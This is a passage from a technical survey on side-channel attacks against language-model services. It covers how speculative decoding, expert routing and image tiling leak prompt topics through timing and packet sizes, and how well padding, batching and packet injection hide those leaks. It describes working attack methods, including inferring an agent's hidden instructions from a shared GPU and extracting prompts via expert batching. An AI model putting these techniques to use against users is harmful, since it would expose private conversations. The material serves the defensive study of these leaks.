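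Recordings can also go out of date. The researchers trained the two-prompt attack once on four models and repeated it over a month. On Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, it stayed as accurate as on the first day. On GPT-3.5, it worked well for weeks and then suddenly did no better than guessing, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model. On GPT-4 Turbo, accuracy declined gradually. An attacker who notices such a change can record new traces.

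Changing a model's temperature setting can have a similar effect. Pouryousef and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of ten models had written an answer, using packet sizes and timing. Its accuracy fell from 93.2 percent to between 75 and 88.8 percent when they changed the temperature after training the classifier.

### Correcting for a busy server

Zhang and colleagues compared how closely response time tracked answer length on their own machine and on a commercial server. The correlation was nearly perfect on their machine but only 0.370 for GPT-4o, which they accessed through OpenAI's API. Length therefore accounted for about 14 percent (0.370 squared) of the variation in GPT-4o's response time.

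The server caused more of this uncertainty than the network did. With outliers excluded, network latency varied by about 30 percent, while the time per output token varied by more than a factor of two. A 200-token answer can therefore take as long as a 400-token answer generated at a less busy time of day.

The researchers corrected for the load by probing the service during the attack. A second machine, in the same city as the victim but on a different network, sent GPT-4o a request every minute and measured the time to first token and the time per output token. The attacker used the median of the five latest measurements to convert the victim's response time into an estimated length. This removes delays that affect both the victim's request and the probes, but not those that affect only the victim.

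With this correction, the attack was 74.7 percent accurate at identifying which of two categories GPT-4o had assigned to a text. It can tolerate large errors in its length estimates because it only has to tell short explanations from long ones. Probing helped most when conditions changed. It raised accuracy by 6 percentage points on the fifth day of the test, but simpler methods did about as well on steadier days.

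The test favoured the attacker in one way. The researchers recorded typical explanation lengths on several days but used the fourth day's recordings throughout, because those separated the two categories best. A real attacker could not have had them on the first three days. The advantage was probably small, since the researchers found that the recordings don't need to come from the same day as the attack.

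### Timing against packet size on a distant server

Wei and colleagues compared the two kinds of evidence on their EAGLE server, which ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on vLLM 1,500 miles from the user. To try a timing attack like Carlini and Nasr's, they changed vLLM to send each token in its own packet, as ChatGPT did. The attacker had 30 recordings of each of the 50 medical questions. Random guessing would identify the right question 2 percent of the time.

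| Temperature | Packet sizes | Arrival times | Arrival times under simulated load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 77.6% | 14.4% | 6.4% |
| 0.6 | 65.6% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.8 | 44.8% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| 1.0 | 24.0% | 4.8% | 2.8% |

To imitate a busy server, the researchers drew the time per iteration from a skewed distribution. They report that this load did not affect the packet-size attack, but their simulation changed only the times, so it could not have affected the sizes. Real server load might make that attack harder, because irregular delays could separate the packets of one iteration or run two iterations together.

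Timing was much more successful on GPT-3.5, at 94.7 percent, and much of the difference comes from the task. Carlini and Nasr's classifier chose between two requests, while Wei and colleagues' chose among 50. As a rough calculation, suppose a classifier gives each candidate a score with normally distributed noise and picks the highest. If it is right 14.4 percent of the time with 50 candidates, it would be right about 78 percent of the time with two.

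The two number requests are also unusually easy to tell apart, while the 50 medical questions had similar kinds of answers. Carlini and Nasr had 250 recordings of each request, eight times as many as Wei and colleagues had of each question.

The choice of classifier also affected accuracy. Wei and colleagues tried the bell-curve method that had worked on GPT-3.5, and with arrival times at temperature 0.3 it was right only 2.6 percent of the time. Even with packet sizes, it was right only 27.2 percent of the time, compared with 77.6 percent for the random forest. Its poor result with arrival times is therefore weak evidence about how much the timing revealed.

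The comparison also put the timing attack at a disadvantage. The packet-size attack used arrival times to group packets into iterations. A timing attack could do the same and count the packets in each group to get the number of tokens per iteration. Wei and colleagues do not report testing this attack, but it would probably have beaten 14.4 percent, at least on a quiet server.

### Timing alone on 28 commercial models

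McDonald and Bar Or tested far more services than anyone else. They trained their classifier on 80 phrasings of the money-laundering question and tested it on the other 20, all at temperature 1. They shuffled these questions among the unrelated ones so that the classifier could not succeed by learning when the server had been busy.

The researchers scored the attack by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the attacker flags more conversations, until every target is caught. They put random guessing at 50 percent and perfect separation at 100 percent. The table shows some of the models, each with its best score from three classifiers.

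| Model and host | Timing only | Packet sizes only | Tokens per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, Microsoft | 85.4% | 91.0% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google | 83.4% | 78.5% | 17.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google | 82.8% | 81.6% | 55.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic | 80.0% | 80.1% | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, OpenAI | 77.8% | 97.1% | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 76.7% | 98.6% | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek | 65.4% | 99.4% | 1 |
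| Mistral Large, Mistral | 64.3% | 100.0% | 1 |
| Nova Pro, Amazon | 57.6% | 74.9% | 1 |

Across all 28 models, the best timing-only scores ranged from 57.6 to 85.4 percent. Packet sizes alone scored at least 97 percent on 17 of the models, so the near-perfect results that drew attention to the attack depended little on timing. Timing did better than packet sizes on only four models, three of them versions of Gemini. On Claude 3 Haiku, timing and packet sizes each scored about 80 percent alone and 91 percent together, so timing can add information that packet sizes lack.

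The timing-only scores do not isolate the effect of speculative decoding or any other speedup. The classifiers padded shorter recordings with zeros, so even without packet sizes, their inputs showed roughly how many messages a reply contained. Answers to 100 versions of one legal question may well have similar lengths, while answers to random questions vary in length. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55 tokens at a time, timing probably reveals mostly the reply's length and overall pace.

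An attack's success depends on the host as well as the model. Attacks using timing alone scored about 8 points higher on Microsoft's copy of GPT-4.1 nano than on OpenAI's. All the recordings predate the defences that several of the companies introduced in the second half of 2025.

### Searching for a rare topic

False alarms are an even bigger problem on real services, where most chats have nothing to do with the attacker's topic. If one chat in 1,000 is about the topic, and a classifier detects 95 percent of those chats but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, only about 9 percent of the chats it flags are about the topic.

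McDonald and Bar Or warn that their precision figures for one target in 10,000 conversations are projections from limited data, and their results show how limited the data are. When the attacker tries to catch half the targets, four of the models in their paper have the same projected precision, 10.5 percent. A single false alarm among about 2,343 background questions, a fifth of the 11,716 they collected, would produce that figure.

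A single false alarm in the test lowers the projected precision from 100 percent to 10.5 percent. Even with no false alarms, a test of that size would not rule out a true false-alarm rate of about 1 in 780. At that rate, an attacker who caught 20 percent of the targets would have a precision of about 1.5 percent.

These projections use the best attack on each model, which usually relied on packet sizes. Timing alone would do much worse. Suppose a timing attack catches half the targets with 80 percent precision when targets make up half of all chats. This performance is plausible for the more exposed models in the table. The attack would then raise false alarms on 12.5 percent of other chats. If only one in 1,000 chats were a target, 99.6 percent of its alarms would be wrong.

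Watching the same person for longer could help the attacker. Suppose one user in 1,000 always asks about the topic and the others never do. With the classifier that detects 95 percent of chats on the topic and falsely flags 1 percent of other chats, a user with one flagged chat has a 9 percent chance of being a target, and a user with two flagged in a row has a 90 percent chance. This assumes the classifier's mistakes are independent, but a bank employee who often asks about financial regulations might set off the same false alarm every time.

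### More recent evidence

Later tests on hosted services mostly combine timing with packet sizes. In 2025, *NetEcho* examined seven common ways of building applications on GPT-4o, DeepSeek and open models, and reports that classifiers could identify medical and legal topics from the encrypted traffic with about 90 percent accuracy. Soleimani and colleagues' results on ChatGPT also depend on both timing and packet sizes. *NetEcho* notes that DeepSeek now uses multi-token prediction in its live service, which could cause the same kind of bursts as other speculative decoders.

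Pouryousef and colleagues ran the models for the largest benchmark from 2026 on their own server, without the internet delays and competing customers that an attacker on a commercial service would face, although the paper's title mentions "Cloud LLM Services". *CacheProbe* (2026) audits live gateways that pass requests on to model providers, but it looks for shared prompt caches, not speculative decoding.

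Nobody appears to have published a timing test of speculative decoding on a commercial chat service as it runs in 2026. The models that Carlini and Nasr tested are more than two years old, and their GPT-3.5 recordings stopped working within about a month. Their two-prompt test took only 1,000 requests per model, so it would be easy to repeat.

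## Which speedups leak most?

No published experiment has compared these speedups on equal terms, so attack success rates can't be used to rank them. How much a speedup leaks depends on how much its work varies, how closely that variation follows the secret, and how clearly an attacker can observe it. Speculative decoding rates high enough on all three to be the most exposed of the speedups known to be in wide use, but it is unclear which drafting method leaks most.

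### Variation, dependence and visibility

Let $S$ be the secret, $W$ the pattern of work the server does, such as the number of tokens in each iteration, and $O$ what the attacker observes. If the attacker learns about $S$ only through $W$, then

$$I(S;O) \leq \min\big(I(S;W),\; I(W;O)\big) \quad \text{and} \quad I(S;W) \leq H(W)$$

Here $I(A;B)$ is the average number of bits that $B$ reveals about $A$, and the entropy $H(W)$ measures how much the work varies. The leak can be no larger than the smallest of these quantities. Even a speedup whose work varies a lot leaks nothing if the variation is independent of the secret or if nobody can observe it.

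For example, an image classifier with three exits can reveal at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits per image. With ten equally common classes, an observer who sees only the exit can guess the class correctly at most 30 percent of the time. A speculative decoder with a draft length of 4 has five possible yields per iteration, so each iteration can reveal up to 2.3 bits. Over 100 iterations, that adds up to as much as 230 bits, while identifying one question out of 50 takes only 5.6.

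More variation doesn't always help the attacker, though. Liu and colleagues found that acceptance varies within an answer, between requests and between datasets, but fingerprinting needs differences between requests that recur when the same request is repeated. Variation that changes with each repeat only adds noise.

The table shows how the methods covered so far compare on the three conditions. The entries are rough judgements because the experiments behind them used different models and tasks.

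| Method | How much the work varies | How closely it follows the secret | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting from a text store (REST) | Widely, with many successful guesses | Closely for repeated questions, even at high temperature | Anyone on the network path |
| Drafting from repeated text (lookahead, prompt lookup) | Usually little, with rare long bursts in prompt lookup | Closely for repeated questions at low temperature | Anyone on the network path |
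| Separate draft model (BiLD) | Moderately | Closely for repeated questions at low temperature | Anyone on the network path |
| Drafting inside the model (EAGLE, Medusa) | Moderately; EAGLE usually yields two to four tokens | Closely for repeated questions at low temperature | Anyone on the network path |
| Early exit | Between a few depths | Weakly for most images, strongly for some | Someone who can time single responses to within milliseconds |
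| Layer skipping | Between dozens or hundreds of paths | Weakly for most images, strongly for some | Someone who can time single responses to within milliseconds |
| Variable answer length | Often tenfold | Closely for some languages, loosely for topics | Anyone on the network path, even without streaming |
| Variable reasoning length | Often tenfold | Loosely for difficulty, unknown for topics | Anyone on the network path, if the server is silent while the model thinks |
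| Quantization and other uniform methods | Not at all | Not at all | Nobody, since they add no signal |

Uniform methods can make an existing timing leak harder to detect. If quantization halves the time per iteration, it also halves the timing differences between easy and hard text, while network jitter stays the same. An attacker who averages repeated measurements then needs about four times as many. Packet sizes don't change, so attacks that use them work as well as before.

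### Eleven methods, five of them tested

Carlini and Nasr classified eleven ways of making language models more efficient. They judged three safe and tested five. The other three had no public implementation, so the researchers studied the algorithms and judged them vulnerable.

| Method | How it works | Does timing depend on content? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Trains a small model to imitate a large one | No | Design |
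| Quantization | Uses lower-precision numbers | No | Design |
| FlashAttention | Uses memory more efficiently | No | Design |
| Speculative decoding | A small model drafts and a large one checks | Yes | Test |
| SpecInfer | Several small models draft a tree of guesses | Yes | Test |
| Medusa | Extra prediction heads draft | Yes | Test |
| Lookahead decoding | Reuses short sequences from earlier guesses | Yes | Test |
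| Consistency language models | Trains a model to guess blocks of tokens more accurately | Yes | Test |
| Speculative streaming | One model both predicts several tokens ahead and checks them | Yes | Design |
| Parallel decoding | Guesses several tokens and revises them until they stop changing | Yes | Design |
| Mixture-of-depths | Skips layers that seem unnecessary | Yes | Design |

The paper is inconsistent about which five methods it tested. Its description of the experiment omits lookahead decoding and adds speculative streaming and parallel decoding, for a total of six. The design argument is convincing, since all three untested methods do less work on easy text, but it shows only that timing depends on content, not how much an attacker could learn.

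Even the tested methods can't be ranked, as Carlini and Nasr warned, because several work only with a specially trained model and their developers started from different base models. A method may therefore look leaky because its model writes longer answers, repeats itself more exactly, or differs more in style between medicine and code.

### Why REST gave the most stable traces

The same problem affects the comparison by Wei and colleagues, who attribute REST's stable traces to its fixed store of text. When a phrase recurs in the answer, REST finds the same stored continuations, so a burst is likely to come at the same place. Lookahead decoding builds its table as it writes, starting from randomly chosen tokens. Two runs could therefore produce the same sentence but guess different parts of it correctly, which would add noise to the traces.

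However, REST's store suited its target model, Vicuna, unusually well. The store held conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats shared by users, and Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations from the same source. REST might produce fewer bursts and a weaker fingerprint with an unrelated store. Running REST and lookahead decoding on the same model would show how much of the difference comes from the drafting method.

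### Why larger and later models leaked more

In Carlini and Nasr's 2024 tests on commercial services, larger models and later releases of GPT-4 leaked more. The leak is probably more visible in larger models because a failed guess delays the next token for longer.

Later releases probably leaked more because the amount of computation they did varied more. Carlini and Nasr had no direct measure of how heavily OpenAI had optimised each model, so they used the release date as a rough substitute. The speed gap between easy and hard requests did grow over the same releases.

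These patterns come from a few models made by two companies, and they don't hold everywhere. In McDonald and Bar Or's later test of 28 models, GPT-4.1 nano on Microsoft's servers had the highest score from timing alone, though it is the smallest model in its family.

### Image shape and processing time

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can leak the shape of an image. Older ones, such as LLaVA v1.5, convert every image to the same square size, so every image takes about the same work. Newer ones, such as LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL, keep more detail by cutting the image into a grid of tiles and adding a reduced copy of the whole. A grid of $m \times n$ tiles gives

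$$N = mn + 1$$

pieces to process. A tall phone photograph might need a $1 \times 2$ grid and three pieces, while a square image needs a $2 \times 2$ grid and five.

*Shape and Substance* (Hadad and Guri, 2026) timed such models on desktop computers, using 250 synthetic images per category. On an Intel processor, LLaVA-NeXT took about 110 seconds for a square image and 48 for a rectangular one, a ratio of 2.3. The two sets of times did not overlap, so time alone identified the shape in every case. On a faster AMD processor, the ratio was 1.61. Qwen2-VL took about 60 percent longer on square images than on rectangular ones, while LLaVA v1.5 took nearly the same time on both.

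The amount of computation varies a lot here and is easy to observe, but an observer can learn little from it about what the image shows. Portrait and landscape images need the same number of tiles, so they took equally long. Among square images, X-rays took less than 3 percent longer than text documents, which is within normal variation.

To learn about the images' content, Hadad and Guri also counted how often the processor failed to find data in its cache. Using both measurements, a simple classifier sorted images into four categories with 84 percent accuracy, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The cache signal disappeared on the AMD machine, probably because its cache was about twice as large.

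Hadad and Guri's attacker is another program on the victim's computer and needs no special privileges to measure the time. They did not test a remote attacker. On a hosted service, extra tiles should lengthen the time to first token, but data-centre chips process images much faster than a desktop processor, so queueing could hide the difference.

Other vision systems could leak in a similar way. Gu and colleagues point out that many object detectors finish by removing duplicate boxes, which takes longer when there are more candidates. Timing might therefore show roughly how crowded a scene is.

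### Which expert handled the token?

A mixture-of-experts model does nearly the same amount of arithmetic for every token, because the router normally picks the same number of equal-sized experts each time. However, which experts it picks depends closely on the text.

Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recorded these choices for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that picks 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. They trained a network to reconstruct text from the choices alone, and it recovered 91.2 percent of the tokens in unseen 32-token passages of web text. A simpler network that processed each token separately recovered 63.1 percent. But the researchers gave the attacker a complete record of the router's choices, which a real attacker would first have to obtain.

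*MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) obtained such information with a program that shared hardware with the victim's model. On a CPU, the program ran on the same core and measured how the model's experts used the cache and memory. On a GPU, it used Nvidia's profiling tools and timed memory accesses to find out which experts had just run. With DeepSeek-V2 Lite, a small open model, the paper reports 99.8 percent success at inferring patients' private inputs from synthetic health records and 92.8 percent at reconstructing the model's responses.

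Ding and colleagues also checked how much the choice of experts depends on the subject of the prompt. Prompts about the common cold and haemophilia produced significantly different loads on 353 of the model's 1,664 experts. For liver cancer and colon cancer, the number was 85, so similar subjects are harder to tell apart. Ding and colleagues argue that an attacker can't easily capture these patterns only by sending prompts and timing the responses, so they turned to the hardware.

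An attacker may not need to identify individual experts. *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could tell if an AI agent's hidden instructions told it to ask for approval before consequential actions. The attacker knew both possible instructions and the agent's task, and had recorded each combination beforehand. It then ran its own small jobs on the same GPU and timed how much the agent's work delayed them.

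In one test, this revealed the right instruction in 46 of 48 cases. An observer on a different GPU in the same server detected no activity. Even when given each request's start time, that observer was right in only 21 of 48 cases, no better than guessing. In a later test on a GPU divided into isolated partitions, a program in a neighbouring partition also detected nothing usable.

An operator might also notice the attack, because in the largest test the attacker's jobs raised the agent's median response time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds. The attack relied on software that runs each chosen expert as a separate job. Some serving software instead combines the experts into a fixed sequence of operations, which should leave less variation to observe.

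There is therefore no evidence of a remote timing leak from expert routing, though one is possible. In one test by Fu and colleagues, requests finished 83 milliseconds sooner on average under the stricter instruction, a difference an observer could measure over the internet. But the attacker's own jobs were slowing the agent during the test, so the difference would probably be smaller on an undisturbed server.

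Routing would be easier to see on a machine that can't fit all the experts in GPU memory. *CCAMoE* (2026) explains that when the router picks an expert that is not on the GPU, the token must wait while the system fetches the expert or runs it on the CPU. *Accelerating Mixture-of-Expert Inference with Adaptive Expert Split Mechanism* (2025) estimates that inference takes about 3.8 times as long when only 40 percent of the chosen experts are in GPU memory as when all of them are. These delays would depend on the text, but neither paper tests whether an eavesdropper could use them.

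*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on expert routing that extracted a victim's whole prompt, using about 100 requests per token. The attacker needs only to have requests in the same batch as the victim's, which a customer might get by chance. The attack works only when experts choose tokens from the whole batch, so that one customer's text can affect another's results. The attacker learned the prompt from those results, not from timing. The researchers demonstrated the attack on a two-layer model.

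### What a fair ranking would need

To compare speedups fairly, researchers would have to run them all on one base model. They would also need to run that model with every speedup switched off, because answer length and word length leak anyway. If $I_{\text{on}}$ and $I_{\text{off}}$ are the bits an attacker learns per answer with and without the speedup, a useful measure is

$$\frac{I_{\text{on}} - I_{\text{off}}}{\text{speedup} - 1}$$

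Suppose one method doubles the speed and leaks 2 extra bits per answer, while another makes the model 1.2 times as fast and leaks 0.8 extra bits. The slower method leaks less in total but twice as much relative to the speed it adds: 4 bits per unit instead of 2, where one unit is the model's original speed. This ratio could be negative for a decoder that blurs word lengths. The comparison also requires equal answer quality, which lossy decoders such as BiLD don't guarantee.

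Published accuracies can give a minimum for the number of bits. If an attack picks the right one of $M$ equally likely questions with probability $p$, it has learned at least

$$\log_2 M - H(p) - (1-p)\log_2(M-1)$$

bits, where $H(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$. Wei and colleagues' packet-size attack on EAGLE was right 77.6 percent of the time at temperature 0.3 and 24 percent at temperature 1. With 50 questions, that is at least 3.6 bits and 0.6 bits, respectively, so the same decoder can leak very different amounts depending on one setting.

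Every method also needs to be tested on the same workload. A good starting point is *SPEED-Bench* (Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built at Nvidia to measure the speed of speculative decoding. It has 880 prompts in 11 categories, chosen to differ from one another as much as possible, and it feeds identical token sequences to each serving system. A separate set of prompts tests speed when a server handles up to 512 requests at once.

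Abramovich and colleagues also explain why random text is a poor substitute for real prompts. The model may classify the text as noise and give a stock reply, which a draft model predicts easily, or it may pick out one word and write about that. In mixture-of-experts models, random text can also send most tokens to a few experts. The benchmark would need several wordings of each question and repeated runs to measure leakage as well as speed, so that researchers could distinguish recognising an answer from inferring its subject.

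The attacker also has to stay the same, with the same classifier, number of recordings and position on the network. On Wei and colleagues' EAGLE server, the change in accuracy from using arrival times instead of packet sizes was larger than many of the differences between decoders.

Finally, the comparison should cover both quiet and busy servers, because load changes the speedup more than it changes the number of accepted guesses. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answering chat requests, Liu and colleagues found that EAGLE's speedup fell from 1.96x to 1.72x as the batch size grew from 1 to 32. If packet sizes leaked the same number of extra bits in both cases, the leak per unit of speed gained would be a third higher on the busier server.

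## How much do padding and aggregation hide?

An operator can keep its speedups and try to disguise their effect on the traffic, but most available defences change only one part of the trace. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) points out that padding doesn't change the timing of messages, and delaying messages leaves their sizes the same.

| Defence | What it hides | What an observer can still see |
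|---|---|---|
| Random padding | The exact size of each message | Timing, number of messages, average size |
| Fixed-size padding | All differences in size | Timing, number of messages |
| Aggregation | The order of fast and slow iterations within a batch | The average pace of each batch, total length |
| Packet splitting | Short bursts | Long slow stretches, total length |
| Packet injection | Which messages carry text | Total duration, and patterns that stand out from the noise |

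### What padding costs

Wei and colleagues tested two kinds of padding against their attack on 50 medical questions. Fixed padding extends the text in every message to 1,024 bytes. Random padding adds between 0 bytes and a chosen maximum, with every amount equally likely. The table shows the attack's accuracy on the exact questions at temperature 0.8. Random guessing is right 2 percent of the time.

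| Padding | Lookahead | REST | BiLD | Size of the text with padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 100% | 49.2% | 1× |
| Random, up to 6 bytes | 25.6% | 90.4% | 26.8% | 1.5–1.9× |
| Random, up to 24 bytes | 8.4% | 48% | 5.2% | 3.1–4.6× |
| Random, up to 48 bytes | 3.6% | 27.2% | 4.8% | 5.1–8.2× |
| Fixed, 1,024 bytes | 3.2% | 2% | 2% | 230× |

With random padding of up to 48 bytes, the attack on REST was 34.4 percent accurate when all the questions began with the same words. On rephrased questions, the padding reduced the attack's accuracy from 40 to 8.4 percent.

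The multiples in the last column overstate how much padding enlarges a whole message. Wei and colleagues counted only the bytes of text, because formatting differs between serving systems. A multiple of 230 implies that the average message held about 4.5 bytes of text, roughly one token. But the servers observed in *NetEcho* and by Carlini and Nasr wrapped each token in about 100 to 264 bytes of formatting. At those sizes, fixed padding would make a whole message about five to eleven times as large, and random padding of up to 48 bytes would add only 9 to 23 percent on average. An answer sent in 300 messages would need about 300 kilobytes of fixed padding, which is little for one user but adds up for a company with millions of users.

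The fixed size could also be smaller. Wei and colleagues chose 1,024 bytes to allow for decoders that produce up to 128 tokens in one iteration. A decoder that never produces more than five tokens could use 80 bytes if it allowed 16 bytes per token and held back any text that didn't fit.

Fixed padding probably protects less than the table suggests. The classifier scored exactly 2 percent on REST and BiLD in all three tests, which is what it would score if every trace looked the same and it always gave the same answer. It therefore can't have used the number of messages, which a real observer could count. That count reveals how many iterations the answer took, which depends on the answer's length and on how many guesses were accepted. The tests also left out timing.

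### Why random padding wears off

If a server adds up to 48 random bytes to each message, a one-token message with 4 bytes of text will be 4 to 52 bytes long, and a five-token message with 20 bytes of text will be 20 to 68. An observer who sees a single message can guess correctly which kind it is 66 percent of the time, and any message over 52 bytes must have five tokens. A decoder with frequent, regular bursts, such as REST, provides many such clues in one answer.

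The observer can also average the noise away. Random padding of up to $D$ bytes has a standard deviation of about $D/\sqrt{12}$, or 14 bytes for $D = 48$. If the same answer appears $n$ times, the error in the average size of each message falls to

$$\frac{D}{\sqrt{12\,n}}$$

Nine recordings would be enough to tell the two messages in the example apart with at most 5 percent error in each direction. Telling one token from two would take about a hundred. A victim rarely receives the same answer that often, but attackers can record their own practice answers as many times as they like, which leaves noise only in the victim's trace.

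Repeated conversations on one topic help an attacker in a similar way. If padding reduces a two-way topic classifier to 60 percent accuracy, a majority vote is right 73 percent of the time over nine independent conversations and 85 percent over 25. If the traces were identical, the classifier would be right 50 percent of the time, however many conversations it used. Fixed sizes make the size part of the trace identical across topics, so averaging the sizes over more conversations doesn't help.

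Random delays have the same weakness. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) examines them as a defence for shared prompt caches, where a quick reply reveals a match (a hit). The proposed system KVGov adds random delays with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds to hide the difference between a 5-millisecond hit and a 50-millisecond miss. If the delays were independent, three repeats would be enough to tell a hit from a miss with the same 5 percent error. According to the paper, random padding against BREACH, an older attack on compressed web traffic, also averaged out over repeated requests.

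### Sending several iterations together

With aggregation, the server holds back tokens from several iterations and sends them in one message. This adds no bytes and saves some formatting overhead, but the text appears in jumps. If each iteration takes 50 milliseconds, a server that aggregates 20 of them sends one message per second, so the user waits a second for the first words.

Wei and colleagues found that aggregating 20 iterations cut the attack's accuracy on known questions to as little as 9.2 percent for lookahead decoding and 11.2 percent for BiLD, but accuracy on REST fell only to 52 percent. On rephrased questions, accuracy on REST fell from 40 to 17.6 percent. The attacker trained on 30 recordings per question in these tests and 20 in the padding tests, so the two sets of results are not exactly comparable.

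REST's 52 percent is striking because so little of the trace is left. If an answer took 100 iterations, the observer would see only five message sizes. But each size is the total for 20 iterations, so it still shows whether that part of the answer was fast or slow. Averaging over a batch removes useful detail, but it also removes small random differences between runs, which may help explain why a very regular decoder remains recognisable.

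A server could instead wait for a fixed number of tokens before sending each message. The message sizes would then reveal less about speculation, but the timing would reveal more. At four tokens per iteration, a batch of 20 tokens takes five iterations, or 250 milliseconds. At two tokens per iteration, it takes 500 milliseconds. An observer can learn the average number of tokens per iteration from the timing if the server fixes the token count, or from the message sizes if it fixes the interval.

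### Spreading out a burst

Packet splitting sends each token in its own message and spreads the messages over the iteration. On its own, this hides nothing from an observer who counts the messages in each iteration, so Wei and colleagues say the server must also limit the messages per iteration and carry the excess tokens into later ones.

Suppose the server sends at most two tokens per iteration, and three iterations yield 5, 1 and 2 tokens. The server sends two each time, leaving 3, then 2, then 2 waiting, and sends the last two one iteration late. An observer sees 2, 2, 2, 2 instead of 5, 1, 2. But if several iterations in a row yield only one token each, the waiting tokens run out and the slow stretch becomes visible.

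A lower limit makes this less likely but gives up some of the speedup. A decoder that averages three tokens per iteration needs 100 iterations for a 300-token answer, or 5 seconds. A limit of two raises that to at least 150 iterations, or 7.5 seconds. Wei and colleagues did not test packet splitting and leave the design of such a decoder to future work. The server would also have to pad the messages, since one-token messages reveal the length of each token.

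### Tests on commercial services

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences against their search for questions about money laundering. They used the same measure as before, where guessing scores about 50 percent. The main results are for GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was highly exposed and hard to protect.

| Defence | Host | Score without | Score with | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% | Live traffic |
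| Batches of five tokens | OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% | Simulation |
| Injected packets | OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% | Simulation |

For the padding test, the researchers recorded traffic from Microsoft's service with its defence on and off. They simulated batching by adding up the sizes and time gaps of every five messages in recorded traces. Simulated batching removed most of the risk for most of the models they tried, but it barely helped GPT-4o mini, and they don't know why. Real batching has also given mixed results. Alibaba's Qwen models already sent about 4.4 tokens per message, yet the attack scored 99 percent against them.

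To test packet injection, the researchers added fake messages of realistic size at random intervals, about two for each real one. This doesn't delay the text, but it makes the traffic two to three times as large. The attack's score using sizes alone fell from 90 to 72.1 percent for Grok 3 mini and from 98.2 to 93.8 percent for GPT-4o mini. Its score using timing alone fell from 83.6 to 75.9 percent for Microsoft's GPT-4.1 nano. The paper describes the timing reductions as 3 to 8 points, but its results show almost no change for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Large. One likely reason is that fake messages don't change when the real answer ends.

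*NetEcho* also simulated fake messages by inserting copies of real ones at random. Against DeepSeek's API, its classifier still identified the right legal topic 93.9 percent of the time with 20 percent extra messages, but only 23.7 percent of the time with 50 percent extra. Random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. The drop is so sudden that the classifier may have failed to learn from the noisier traces even though they still contained the information. The results were also erratic in places. In one test, accuracy rose from 69 percent with 1 percent extra messages to 94 percent with 5 percent extra.

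In *NetEcho*, the benefit of padding depended on whether the service showed a speculation pattern. Without token lengths, the attack on GPT-4o was no better than guessing. On DeepSeek, which predicts several tokens at once, the number of tokens in each burst was enough to identify the disease about 73 percent of the time and the legal topic about 54 percent.

McDonald and Bar Or believe that Microsoft's padding has probably made the attack no practical risk with current techniques. Their earlier results give this some support, despite the high score of 92.9 percent. Microsoft's GPT-4o mini scored 93.4 percent in the main test without padding, yet the projected precision was only 2.3 percent for an attacker trying to catch a tenth of the targets when one conversation in 10,000 was a target. That is too imprecise for mass screening, but the remaining signal could still help someone who watches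 a single person.

In a podcast interview in December 2025, McDonald advised providers to combine random padding with batches of about ten tokens. Modern models produce that many tokens so quickly that users would hardly notice the delay. The paper tests each defence separately, so the strength of the combination is unknown. McDonald also recalled that in live trials the classifier often recognised the topic before the answer had finished, so hiding only the total length would not be enough.

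### What providers have deployed

The first defences followed the token-length attack by Weiss and colleagues. In March 2024, Cloudflare announced in *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* that its AI service now added a field called "p", containing text of random length, to every streamed message. In its published example, the padding ranges from 2 to 37 characters. Cloudflare added the same padding to AI Gateway, which passes requests to other companies' models. Existing software needed no changes.

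McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers of their own attack in June 2025. By November, four companies had responded with fixes:

| Provider | Date of fix | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2025 | A field called "obfuscation" |
| xAI | August 2025 | Not described |
| Mistral | September 2025 | A field called "p" |
| Microsoft | October 2025 | The same kind of field as OpenAI |

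Other providers declined for various reasons, and several never replied despite repeated messages. McDonald and Bar Or don't identify these providers. The tests also covered models hosted by Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Groq and Lambda, but the lack of an announcement from a company doesn't prove that it refused or that its service is unprotected. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba already batched tokens, though McDonald and Bar Or think the companies did so for efficiency or appearance.

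OpenAI's defence was still in place in November 2026. *Streaming events*, in OpenAI's developer reference, lists the obfuscation field as included by default to "normalize the size of streamed chunks". This could mean that all messages are padded to the same size, in which case the padding could not be averaged away. Microsoft, however, describes the field as random text of variable length, which can be averaged away. Neither description mentions changes to timing.

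There is little evidence of how well these defences work in 2026. The large benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues used models on the researchers' own server, so it can't show what the providers' padding hides.

### Protection that ends too early

Many people use a language model through another company's application. A legal chatbot, for example, may run on GPT-4o. The chatbot's server requests an answer from OpenAI, unpacks each message and forwards the text to the customer's browser. OpenAI's padding or batching protects the connection between the two companies, but an eavesdropper on the customer's Wi-Fi sees the connection to the browser, over which the chatbot may send one unpadded token at a time.

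*NetEcho* measured the difference. The table shows how often its classifier picked the correct topic from ten options, using both the burst pattern and the text lengths.

| Service | Diseases | Legal clauses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, through OpenAI's API | 73.0% | 80.7% |
| A chatbot built on GPT-4o | 92.0% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek, through its API | 93.7% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek's own chatbot | 98.2% | 92.9% |

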